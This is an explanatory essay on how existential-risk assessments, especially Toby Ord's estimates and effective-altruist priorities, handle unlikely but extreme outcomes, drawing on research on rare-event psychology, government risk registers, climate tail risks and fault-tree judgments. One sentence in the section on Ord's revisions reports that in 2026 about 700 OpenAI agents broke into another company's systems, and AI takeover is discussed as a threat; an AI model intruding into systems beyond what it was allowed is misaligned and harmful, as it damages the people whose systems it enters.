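# Unlikely but extreme outcomes in existential-risk assessment, and how effective altruists have dealt with them

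## What an existential-risk assessment contains and what it can miss

An existential-risk assessment has four steps: listing the threats that could destroy humanity's future, estimating how likely each one is, ranking them, and allocating money and work to where they would reduce the danger most. An unlikely but extreme outcome can be overlooked at any of these steps. The same steps can also give one threat so much priority that the others get very little money or work.

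An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord counts extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the chance that no humans survive. A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. The influenza of 1918, which killed at least 3% of the world's population, was a global catastrophe but far from an existential one. Even a war that killed most people would not be existential if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

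Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gave the example of an asteroid, where he dates the catastrophe to the last moment when people could still have launched a deflection mission or stockpiled enough food.

People who quote his figures sometimes blur these terms. A speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May defined extinction as the complete loss of the species, then gave Ord's 1 in 6 as the odds of it. But Ord's 1 in 6 also covers futures in which people survive with no prospect of recovery. His estimate for extinction alone must be somewhat lower, but his table does not list it separately.

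Many of the people who make and use these assessments belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many are also longtermists, who regard improving the very long-run future as a key moral priority. Both groups rely heavily on expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the movement, gives a simple example. If there is a 3% chance that everyone dies this century and the population is 10 billion, the expected number of deaths is 300 million. For a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, the expected number is 100 million.

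So far the two dangers are of similar size. The article also quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who estimated that some 500 trillion people would be born over the next 10 million years if humanity lasted that long at a steady population. Three per cent of 500 trillion is 15 trillion. For a longtermist who accepts Sagan's number, the small chance of extinction outweighs the billion-death disaster by about 150,000 to 1, provided the world recovers from that disaster. Few things in the subject affect how seriously someone takes an unlikely outcome as much as whether they count these future people.

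A large expected loss is still not enough to make a threat the best place for the next pound or the next career. To choose between causes, 80,000 Hours applies a test with three parts:

- scale, or how many people the problem affects;
- neglectedness, or how few people already work on it;
- tractability (80,000 Hours calls it solvability), or how easy it is to make progress.

The test is meant to estimate marginal value, the good that the next unit of money or work would do given what others already spend. Ten million dollars doubles the budget of a field that has ten million, and adds 0.1% to the budget of a field that has ten billion. If the easy work gets done first, the small field will usually gain more from the money. But it may gain nothing if nobody knows what to do about the problem.

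### Ord's estimates

Ord's table from *The Precipice* is useful because it covers a wide range of risks. The percentages in the right-hand column are converted from his odds.

| Existential catastrophe via | Chance within the next 100 years | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | ~1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | ~1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Stellar explosion | ~1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 |
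| *Total natural risk* | ~1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Nuclear war | ~1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | ~1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | ~1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | ~1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Engineered pandemics | ~1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | ~1 in 10 | 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | ~1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | ~1 in 50 | 2 |
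| *Total anthropogenic risk* | ~1 in 6 | 17 |
| *Total existential risk* | ~1 in 6 | 17 |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by people, and "unaligned" AI is AI whose goals conflict with human values. Two of the four largest entries, "unforeseen" and "other", are categories that don't correspond to a single threat, which is a methodological problem for anyone listing risks.

The total follows from the entries, near enough. If the threats are independent, the chance of getting through the century is the chance of avoiding each one, multiplied together:

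0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.82

The asteroid and stellar entries are too small to change the result. The other entries combine to give about an 18% chance of catastrophe. An exact 1 in 6 would be 16.7%, and rounding easily accounts for the difference. Adding the entries gives 19%, which is too high because it counts twice any century in which two of the catastrophes would have happened.

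Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. He meant each to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that any of them could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower. Dividing every entry by three gives a combined risk of about 6%, while multiplying every entry by three gives about 47%. The AI entry accounts for most of that range. Changing it alone by a factor of 3 lowers the total to 12% or raises it to 36%, whereas tripling the nuclear war entry adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

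Even a factor of 3 may be too small a margin of error. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found it surprisingly narrow for such a subject and thought that even the order of magnitude might remain uncertain however much research was done. A reader replied that the margin could simply reflect rounding, since rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes a figure by at most a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. But rounding is only one source of error. Aird (2020) also compiled a database of other people's estimates, in which the figures for nuclear war range from 0.005%, for extinction or permanent collapse within a hundred years, to 1%, for extinction by 2100. The definitions differ a little, but hardly enough to explain a 200-fold spread.

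Ord did not claim that the evidence in his book would compel anyone to adopt his numbers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he gave the numbers because it would have been almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" for a whole book without saying whether he meant one in a million or something far higher. He explained that his AI figure is a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. His total of 1 in 6 assumes that people will recognize the dangers and respond. If they mostly carry on as they are, his guess is 1 in 3.

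The table has no row for war between great powers, so a reader could easily miss it, and anyone who allocates effort row by row will give it none. Ord treats such a war as a risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) borrows this term from him for something that may not be an existential risk in itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other this century. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, or seventeen times the entry for nuclear war.

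### What Ord has changed since

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. He saw plenty of change in pandemic and AI risk, but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. A drawback of such a coarse scale is that a risk could double without changing the table.

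He lowered his estimate of climate risk mostly because extreme warming had become less likely. When he wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a two-thirds chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. That left roughly a 1 in 6 chance of more than 4.5°C, where much of the existential risk lay. The IPCC has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C and put the chance of a figure below 5°C at 95%. Emissions are also following a lower path than the worst scenario assumed. The news was not all good, because the bottom of the warming range went up.

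On nuclear war, Ord pointed to the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States, and the prospect of growing arsenals. The AI part of the talk has become outdated fastest. One of his more hopeful points was that language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about in 2020, are not inherently agents that pursue goals in the world. Companies have since built many agents from them, and in the summer of 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems.

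Ord does not appear to have published a revised table since the talk. In a later podcast with The Generalist, he still put the odds of a civilisation-ending catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6.

### Unlikely threats, and unlikely extremes of familiar ones

A stellar explosion close enough to end civilisation is unlikely to happen at all. Aird records that Ord reached his 1 in 1,000 estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war by combining a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century with a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. On those numbers the war itself is not very improbable, but the tail outcome, a result far more severe and much less likely than the usual one, is fifty times less likely than the war.

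Extreme outcomes of a well-known threat are easy to overlook because people may assume that whoever works on the threat has also dealt with its extreme form. This assumption turned out to be wrong for asteroids. While researching his book, Ord was surprised to learn that none of the methods for deflecting asteroids would work on one large enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one that is 1 kilometre across, so it is about a thousand times harder to push off course. He did not blame the engineers, who had reasonably concentrated on the smaller and far more frequent impacts. But a government that funds asteroid deflection might well believe, wrongly, that it has bought protection against extinction.

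### Three kinds of neglect

Someone who calls a threat "neglected" could mean that the assessment leaves it out, that the assessment underestimates its probability, or that the assessment includes it but it gets no resources. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

A list of risks can omit a threat that has long existed. Scientists did not confirm that asteroids cause impact craters until 1960, and researchers first proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs, so a careful assessment from 1950 would have left asteroids out. A threat from new technology may not even exist yet when the list is made. 80,000 Hours points out that people asked in 1900 to name the greatest risks to civilisation would have been unlikely to suggest nuclear weapons, genetic engineering or AI.

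Setting a probability too low is a harder mistake to notice, because the threat still appears in the table, only near the bottom. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi told colleagues that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and four years later he was overseeing the first reactor. Fermi found out how his estimate turned out, but a forecaster who gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe over a century will probably never learn whether 1 in 100 would have been more accurate.

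Some threats are on everyone's list and rated as serious, yet hardly anyone funds work on them. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, but when his book came out, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. Funding for nuclear security fell when the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew at a time when Ord thought the danger was growing.

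However, a small budget isn't necessarily a mistake. Low spending on stellar explosions is no cause for concern when the risk is one in a billion, and a serious threat may receive little money because no one has found useful work to fund. Ord's probabilities are not enough to determine whether a budget is too small because, as Aird noted, they bear mainly on scale and hardly at all on tractability or neglectedness.

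AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, was once an unlikely outcome that few people outside a small circle worried about. According to Ord, existential risk from AI went from a speculative academic concern to a major topic in global governance in about 16 months, starting in late 2022. By September 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* had published *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 was for a whole century and included outcomes other than extinction.

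Some people now think risks other than AI are being neglected. The economist Harford (2026) complains in *The problem with P(doom)* that AI is distracting people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He does not measure the shift in attention, and Ord does not mention AI as a cause when he describes the collapse in nuclear funding. But AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's table, and effective altruists disagree about whether it should rank so far above the other risks.

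## Why people and governments pay little attention to rare disasters

Most people judge a danger largely by what they have seen happen. This works badly for rare disasters, because most people have never seen one. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a person has about a 95% chance of not seeing it in 50 years.

### Learning from experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), measured how people's choices differ when they learn about risks from experience rather than from a description. They offered 100 students in Haifa gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read a description of each gamble, including the probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and could press them as often as they liked to see what they paid before making a single choice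 that counted. In the gamble most like a rare disaster, 25 students in each group chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The risky option was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. It was chosen by 36% of the students who had read the description and 72% of those who had learned by pressing the buttons.

The students gave rare outcomes little weight partly because they stopped sampling early. Across the six gambles they pressed the buttons a median of 15 times, or about seven times per button, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of not turning up in seven draws. All 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied took the risk, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted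 only 59%. If people outside the laboratory behave the same way, even someone who has lived through a disaster may give it little weight long afterwards.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that this could simply be sampling error. On their account, the students responded sensibly to samples that happened to contain too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The dispute matters less for human extinction than for theories of choice, because nobody has seen human extinction, so sampling error alone would be enough to make people neglect it.

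The effect extends beyond one group of students. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports that choices from description and choices from experience differ by an average of 13.3 percentage points when the rare event has a probability of 5% or less. But such events are still fairly common by the standards of existential risk. The rarest in the 2004 experiment had a probability of 2.5%, which is 25 times Ord's figure for nuclear war over a century.

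Experience can make people more careful as well as less. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of South Korea, where people have lived through well over a hundred North Korean missile tests and mostly ignore new ones. But the country responded to COVID-19 faster than almost any other, and many observers attribute this to its 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, which the authorities had handled badly.

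### When people overreact

The students who read descriptions made the opposite mistake, choosing as if the rare loss were more likely than it was. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, predicts this mistake. Economists have used the theory to explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Just asking people to imagine an event can also make them think it more likely, according to research that Hertwig and Wulff review. Learning about a threat from a table like Ord's is much like reading the descriptions given to the students, so people who study existential risk could plausibly give some rare threats too much weight.

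The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman thinks people struggle to keep in mind that something is both terrible and very unlikely, so they focus on one and ignore the other. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), he compares a hazard that kills 50 people a year across a country with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of killing a neighbourhood of 5,000 people during the next decade. The expected number of deaths is 50 a year in both cases, but he thinks people will tolerate the first and be outraged by the second. He thinks they react differently when a catastrophe is so unlikely that it is hard to believe, because they then treat it as impossible. Strong fear can also cause denial, and people who believe they can do nothing about a danger may stop thinking about it.

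Public alarm can also reinforce itself. Kuran and Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), describe how activists can make a danger so prominent that the public demands regulation, sometimes with harmful results. They wanted civil servants to be more insulated from this pressure.

Effective altruists have themselves published at least one exaggerated figure. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a research group within the movement, claimed that an ordinary person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as on the road. The claim relied on the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, which used a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. As Sandman recounts, the review had only assumed that figure for a modelling exercise. The group published a correction after a critic pointed this out.

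People ignore some rare risks and panic about others. They tend to overweight a rare event when someone describes it to them with a probability, or when they have a recent, memorable case in mind. They tend to underweight it when they rely on their own uneventful experience, and perhaps also when it is too far outside that experience to be believable. Most of the threats in Ord's table fall into the second group for most of the public, though AI has been moving towards the first.

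### How bad people think extinction would be

People may also fail to respond to the size of a disaster. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to compare aid programmes, two of which would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. About 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, and 14% preferred the larger one. The paper also cites a study in which the perceived size of a war grew with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths would seem only about twice as large (9^0.32 ≈ 2). The paper gives "about three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5. When the researchers presented the same deaths as a daily rate, the exponent rose to 0.99, meaning that perceived size grew almost in proportion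 to deaths.

The refugee experiment has not replicated well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated it in *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), and FORRT's database of replications lists three failed attempts that found the opposite effect, under the entry *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. The database classes the overall outcome for the paper as mixed.

Evidence from charitable giving is consistent with the original paper. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) found that compassion may begin to fall as soon as a second person is in danger. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (2020) describes how daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold after newspapers printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a drowned three-year-old. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May attracted far less coverage. But a photograph of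 a child differs from a report of a shipwreck in many ways besides the number of dead.

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, which raises the question of whether people see it as uniquely bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants, including 83% of the British sample and 66% of the Oxford students, ranked them in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third regarded extinction as uniquely bad. Other participants considered zebras instead of humans, or sterility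 instead of death, or received extra information about the future.

| Scenario | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
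| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who regarded extinction as uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.*

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder roughly doubled the share who saw extinction as uniquely bad, so many people probably had not thought about the future before it, though it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. A person who thinks harm to the living matters most can also pick the first gap without being mistaken. The right-hand column covers only 65 people, whom the researchers selected because they considered existential risk the most important cause, so its high figures are unsurprising. The figures still show how differently this group values the tail outcome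 from the public it hopes to persuade.

Newer surveys suggest that the public gives extinction a low priority even though it doesn't think extinction is very unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Asked how likely extinction would have to be to become society's top priority, Americans gave a median answer of 30% and Chinese participants 40%. Americans who ranked eight social issues placed extinction sixth on average, below law and order and above transport.

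Coleman and colleagues also tried to change these priorities. In one experiment, they first asked people at what probability the death of everyone in a city of one million would become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than before. In another, a short course in expected value changed neither the threshold nor the priorities, but it lowered people's median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

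People answer questions about small probabilities unreliably, so the 5% may not mean much. The data also date from 2022 to early 2024, before much of the recent alarm about AI. Even so, the experiments suggest that publishing better probabilities may not be enough to change what the public wants governments to do.

### Why institutions don't correct the neglect

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that governments are likely to mismanage rare catastrophes, even though they employ specialists partly so that policy does not depend on individuals' own experience. He contrasts these catastrophes with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Societies can learn from a collapsing fishery and agree on limits, but a catastrophe that happens once, and may destroy the society, gives them no chance to learn.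 Wiener thinks this inability to learn is a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty is, since people can safely handle many uncertain risks by trial and error.

He also observes that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public often worries more than experts about familiar, vivid dangers.

Politicians have weak incentives to listen to those experts. They must pay for prevention now, and if it works, voters see nothing happen. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, but found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparedness. When a threat is global, each country also pays the whole cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with everyone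 else.

Legal liability normally gives companies a reason to be careful, but this incentive weakens as the possible damage grows, a problem Wiener calls underdeterrence. Suppose a company with £1 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is £1 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth £500 million a year to society but only £500,000 to the company, so the company would refuse to pay £10 million for it. Human extinction would leave no courts and nobody to sue.

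### Planning for a "reasonable worst case"

Even a government that prepares for disasters can overlook the worst ones because of how it assesses risks. The United Kingdom maintains a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst version they find plausible after discounting highly unlikely variations, and then estimate its likelihood and impact.

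In the 2023 register, the reasonable worst case for a pandemic is a disease that makes half the population ill and kills 2.5% of those who fall ill, or about 840,000 people. If, for illustration, such a pandemic had a 5% chance of happening in the next five years and one ten times as deadly had a 0.5% chance, each would contribute 42,000 expected deaths. Officials who discounted the deadlier pandemic as a highly unlikely variation would leave half of these expected deaths out of their assessment. They would also leave out an extinction-level pandemic, no matter how many future people someone thought it would prevent from existing.

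The method makes sense because a hospital needs a definite number of patients to plan for, and preparing for every conceivable disaster would use up money that could save more lives elsewhere. Preparations for 840,000 deaths would also help somewhat in a worse pandemic. But the method depends on officials' sense of what is plausible. The 2017 register allowed for up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease other than influenza, whereas COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

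*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, criticised the government for looking only two years ahead, for excessive secrecy, and for giving too little attention to unlikely but high-impact risks. A two-year horizon makes almost any existential threat look negligible. For example, Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over a century comes to about 1 in 1,500 over two years if the risk is spread evenly.

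The government has since extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards. In July 2024 the official COVID-19 inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk. The January 2025 register still used reasonable worst cases.

A 2022 US law required the federal government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks, and the research organisation RAND carried out the work. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. RAND judged that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the following decade. By starting from disasters that could set back civilisation, the assessment avoids the British problem of removing them at the outset. But an assessment is only a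 first step, and the US government has the same incentives as others not to spend money on prevention.

### The dispute over extreme climate change

Climate change is a useful test of these explanations because it is one of the world's most studied risks. If researchers neglect its extreme outcomes, the reason cannot be that climate change as a whole gets too little attention.

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared how often IPCC reports mentioned different levels of warming with how likely each level was. The reports mentioned 1.5°C and 2°C far more often than their likelihood justified, and 3°C and above far less often. A follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues (2022) found that the IPCC's focus had shifted towards lower temperatures over time. This is partly because governments set goals of 1.5°C and 2°C in the 2015 Paris Agreement and asked the IPCC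 for a special report on the lower one. The scientists were answering the question they had been asked, as were the engineers who worked on deflecting smaller asteroids.

Counting mentions is a crude measure, since one chapter on 4°C could matter more than a hundred passing references to 2°C. The comparison also depends on assumptions about future emissions.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called for research on how climate change could cause mass deaths or societal collapse, including through war, famine and financial crises that reinforce one another. It also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. It blamed the neglect of these risks partly on the Paris goals and partly on a scientific culture of erring on the side of "least drama".

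Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that climate researchers already pay too much attention to extreme outcomes, because a large share of studies use scenarios with implausibly high emissions. They also worried that exaggerated warnings do harm. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic outcomes were plausible and still neglected, and that people could study them safely.

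The two sides are partly measuring different things. Researchers can assume very high emissions and calculate the effect on wheat yields in 2100 without examining whether a food shortage would lead to war. Thousands of such studies would support Burgess and colleagues' complaint about scenarios but leave Kemp and colleagues' questions unanswered. The improved outlook for emissions, which Ord also noted, supports Burgess and colleagues' view of how likely extreme warming is. It is much less informative about how badly societies would cope with 3°C of warming, and the case for more research seems strongest there.

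## Drawing up the list of threats

Researchers have to identify a risk before they can estimate it. They find risks by studying past disasters, working out what existing technologies could do, and asking specialists what new dangers they expect, which is called horizon scanning. Their lists vary greatly in length. *What could go wrong?*, an entry in a running literature review on societal collapse, compares several of them. For the longest, Tähtinen and colleagues (2024) read 1,714 documents, interviewed 54 experts and listed 153 possible crises, including hyperinflation and the militarisation of space. Sepasspour (2023) instead looked for the global catastrophic risks mentioned most often in 31 books and 7 reports, and found eight: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids and other near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions.

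Past disasters are the firmest starting point, but people tend to treat the worst one they remember as the worst that can happen. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites a 1962 study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, in which people seemed to think that losses larger than those from recent floods were not worth worrying about. Starting from technologies avoids this problem, but only for technologies that exist or that somebody has proposed.

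Horizon scanning looks further ahead, but its usual procedure tends to filter out unfamiliar ideas. In a 2024 scan by Dal Prá and colleagues, also described in *What could go wrong?*, 32 scientists submitted 96 issues they thought were getting too little attention, then kept the 15 that a majority considered most important. A danger that only one or two of them understood could easily have been dropped, even though finding such dangers is much of the point of a scan.

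A list of threats can leave out those that nobody has imagined, those that most experts find too odd, and combinations of lesser failures that would be catastrophic only together. Governments can also overlook odd threats that researchers have identified. Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the United Nations' digital library and found that nuclear war made up 69% of explicit mentions of existential risk, while AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes got little or no attention. Their search predates the recent alarm about AI.

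The obvious remedy is to add a row called "other", but psychologists have found that people tend to assign too little probability to such a catch-all row.

### The car that wouldn't start

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that branch from a failure into its possible causes, to assess systems with few accident records. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people judge such a diagram when some branches are missing. They chose a familiar failure, a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches for named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

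The researchers showed 93 students the full tree and asked how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named causes removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The researchers also repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

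| Who saw the shortened tree | Causes removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | "Other" if nothing had been lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

*The last column adds the shares that people with the full tree gave to the removed causes.*

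In the first group, the removed causes accounted for 39 percentage points, but the share given to "other" rose by only 6. The students gave the rest to the causes they could still see, so the battery's share went from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely. A short list can therefore make the total danger look smaller and distort how it is divided among causes.

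Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the comparable students moved only 16%. But the mechanics' figure for "other" was still less than half what it should have been. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still failed to adjust completely.

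These were small groups, and the researchers compared them with one another, not with records of actual breakdowns. Even the full tree may not have produced correct answers. Mechanics who saw it attributed 41% of failures to the battery, while students attributed 26%, so at least one group was far from the true figure. The experiment does establish that people's answers depend heavily on which causes they are shown.

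Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, set out to test three possible explanations for the effect. The first is availability, meaning that missing causes may not come to mind. The second is ambiguity, meaning that people may stretch a listed category to cover a missing cause, for instance by reasonably counting some ignition faults as battery faults. The third is credibility, meaning that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. A reader of an expert's list of existential risks has good reason to trust it in this way, but will be wrong whenever there is an important risk the expert doesn't know about.

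### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is A's share of the total support:

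P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

According to the theory, unpacking a description into its parts also usually increases its support. "All other problems" gets less support than "a faulty starter, a faulty ignition, vandalism or some other problem", though for the first group of students both descriptions covered the same problems.

Suppose that the support for each cause equals the percentage the students gave it on the full tree. The three causes left on the first shortened tree then have 53.3 units of support between them, and "other" needs about 8.7 units to receive 14% of the total. It had 7.8 on the full tree, so absorbing three more causes with a combined support of 39 units added less than one unit.

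Unpacking a hypothesis into specific possibilities raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. If this holds for existential risks, someone who reads ten detailed stories about how AI could end civilisation will probably think that outcome more likely than someone who sees a single row labelled "AI". Having many published scenarios would then raise a threat's judged probability relative to threats grouped under "other". But we can't tell from the theory whether the first reader is too worried or the second not worried enough.

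Support theory also has exceptions. It implies that when people judge two hypotheses that together cover every possibility, the two probabilities add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that. So a given list of existential risks may not be off by the same amount as the students' answers, or even in the same direction.

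### Ord's "other" and "unforeseen" rows

Ord left room for threats he might have missed. He gave 1 in 50 to "other" risks caused by people and 1 in 30 to "unforeseen" ones, which together make about 5%, more than a quarter of the total risk in his table. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the "other" row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. These are largely threats that people have imagined but many experts would find odd. The "unforeseen" row is for threats nobody has thought of.

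In the same commentary, Aird pointed out how large the two numbers are. Ord's figure for "other" is 20 times his figure for either nuclear war or climate change, and his figure for "unforeseen" is about 33 times as high. If the five dangers under "other" shared its 2% equally, each would be four times as great a risk as nuclear war. If Ord is right, at least one must be that high or higher, and Aird guessed that dystopias and nanotechnology were the most likely candidates.

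Aird compared these figures with the seven problems that 80,000 Hours then recommended people work on. The seven included nuclear security and extreme climate change, but none of the specific dangers in the "other" row. Three were broader: research into global priorities, building effective altruism, and improving how institutions make decisions. Aird thought these were among the best ways to deal with unlisted threats, so the gap was smaller than it first appears. He still suggested giving the broad work more emphasis and writing separate guides to some of the neglected dangers. Ord's own policy recommendations also included horizon scanning for new risks, but nothing aimed specifically at the "other" ones.

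Ord's 1 in 30 for the unforeseen may be too low. To be consistent, the mechanics would have had to double their figure for "other", and the first group of students would have had to multiply theirs by 3.3. The same corrections would raise Ord's figure to 1 in 15 or 1 in 9, the second of which is slightly more than he gives AI. However, Ord thought about the unforeseen deliberately and gave it a large share of the total, so he may not have made the students' mistake. The calculation shows how sensitive the ranking is to a number for which there is hardly any evidence.

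### How much effort should go into looking?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, suggests that the "other" category could be much larger. Its author asks readers to imagine every possible future in which humanity dies out this century and estimate what percentage of those extinctions each threat would cause. The author thinks it plausible, though by no means certain, that threats nobody has thought of yet would cause most of them.

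The main argument resembles the 80,000 Hours example about 1900, but is set in 1930. Experts listing threats then would probably have named pandemics and war, without nuclear weapons in mind. Rogue AI and engineered pandemics would have fallen under "other", yet less than a century later, many effective altruists consider them the two most important threats.

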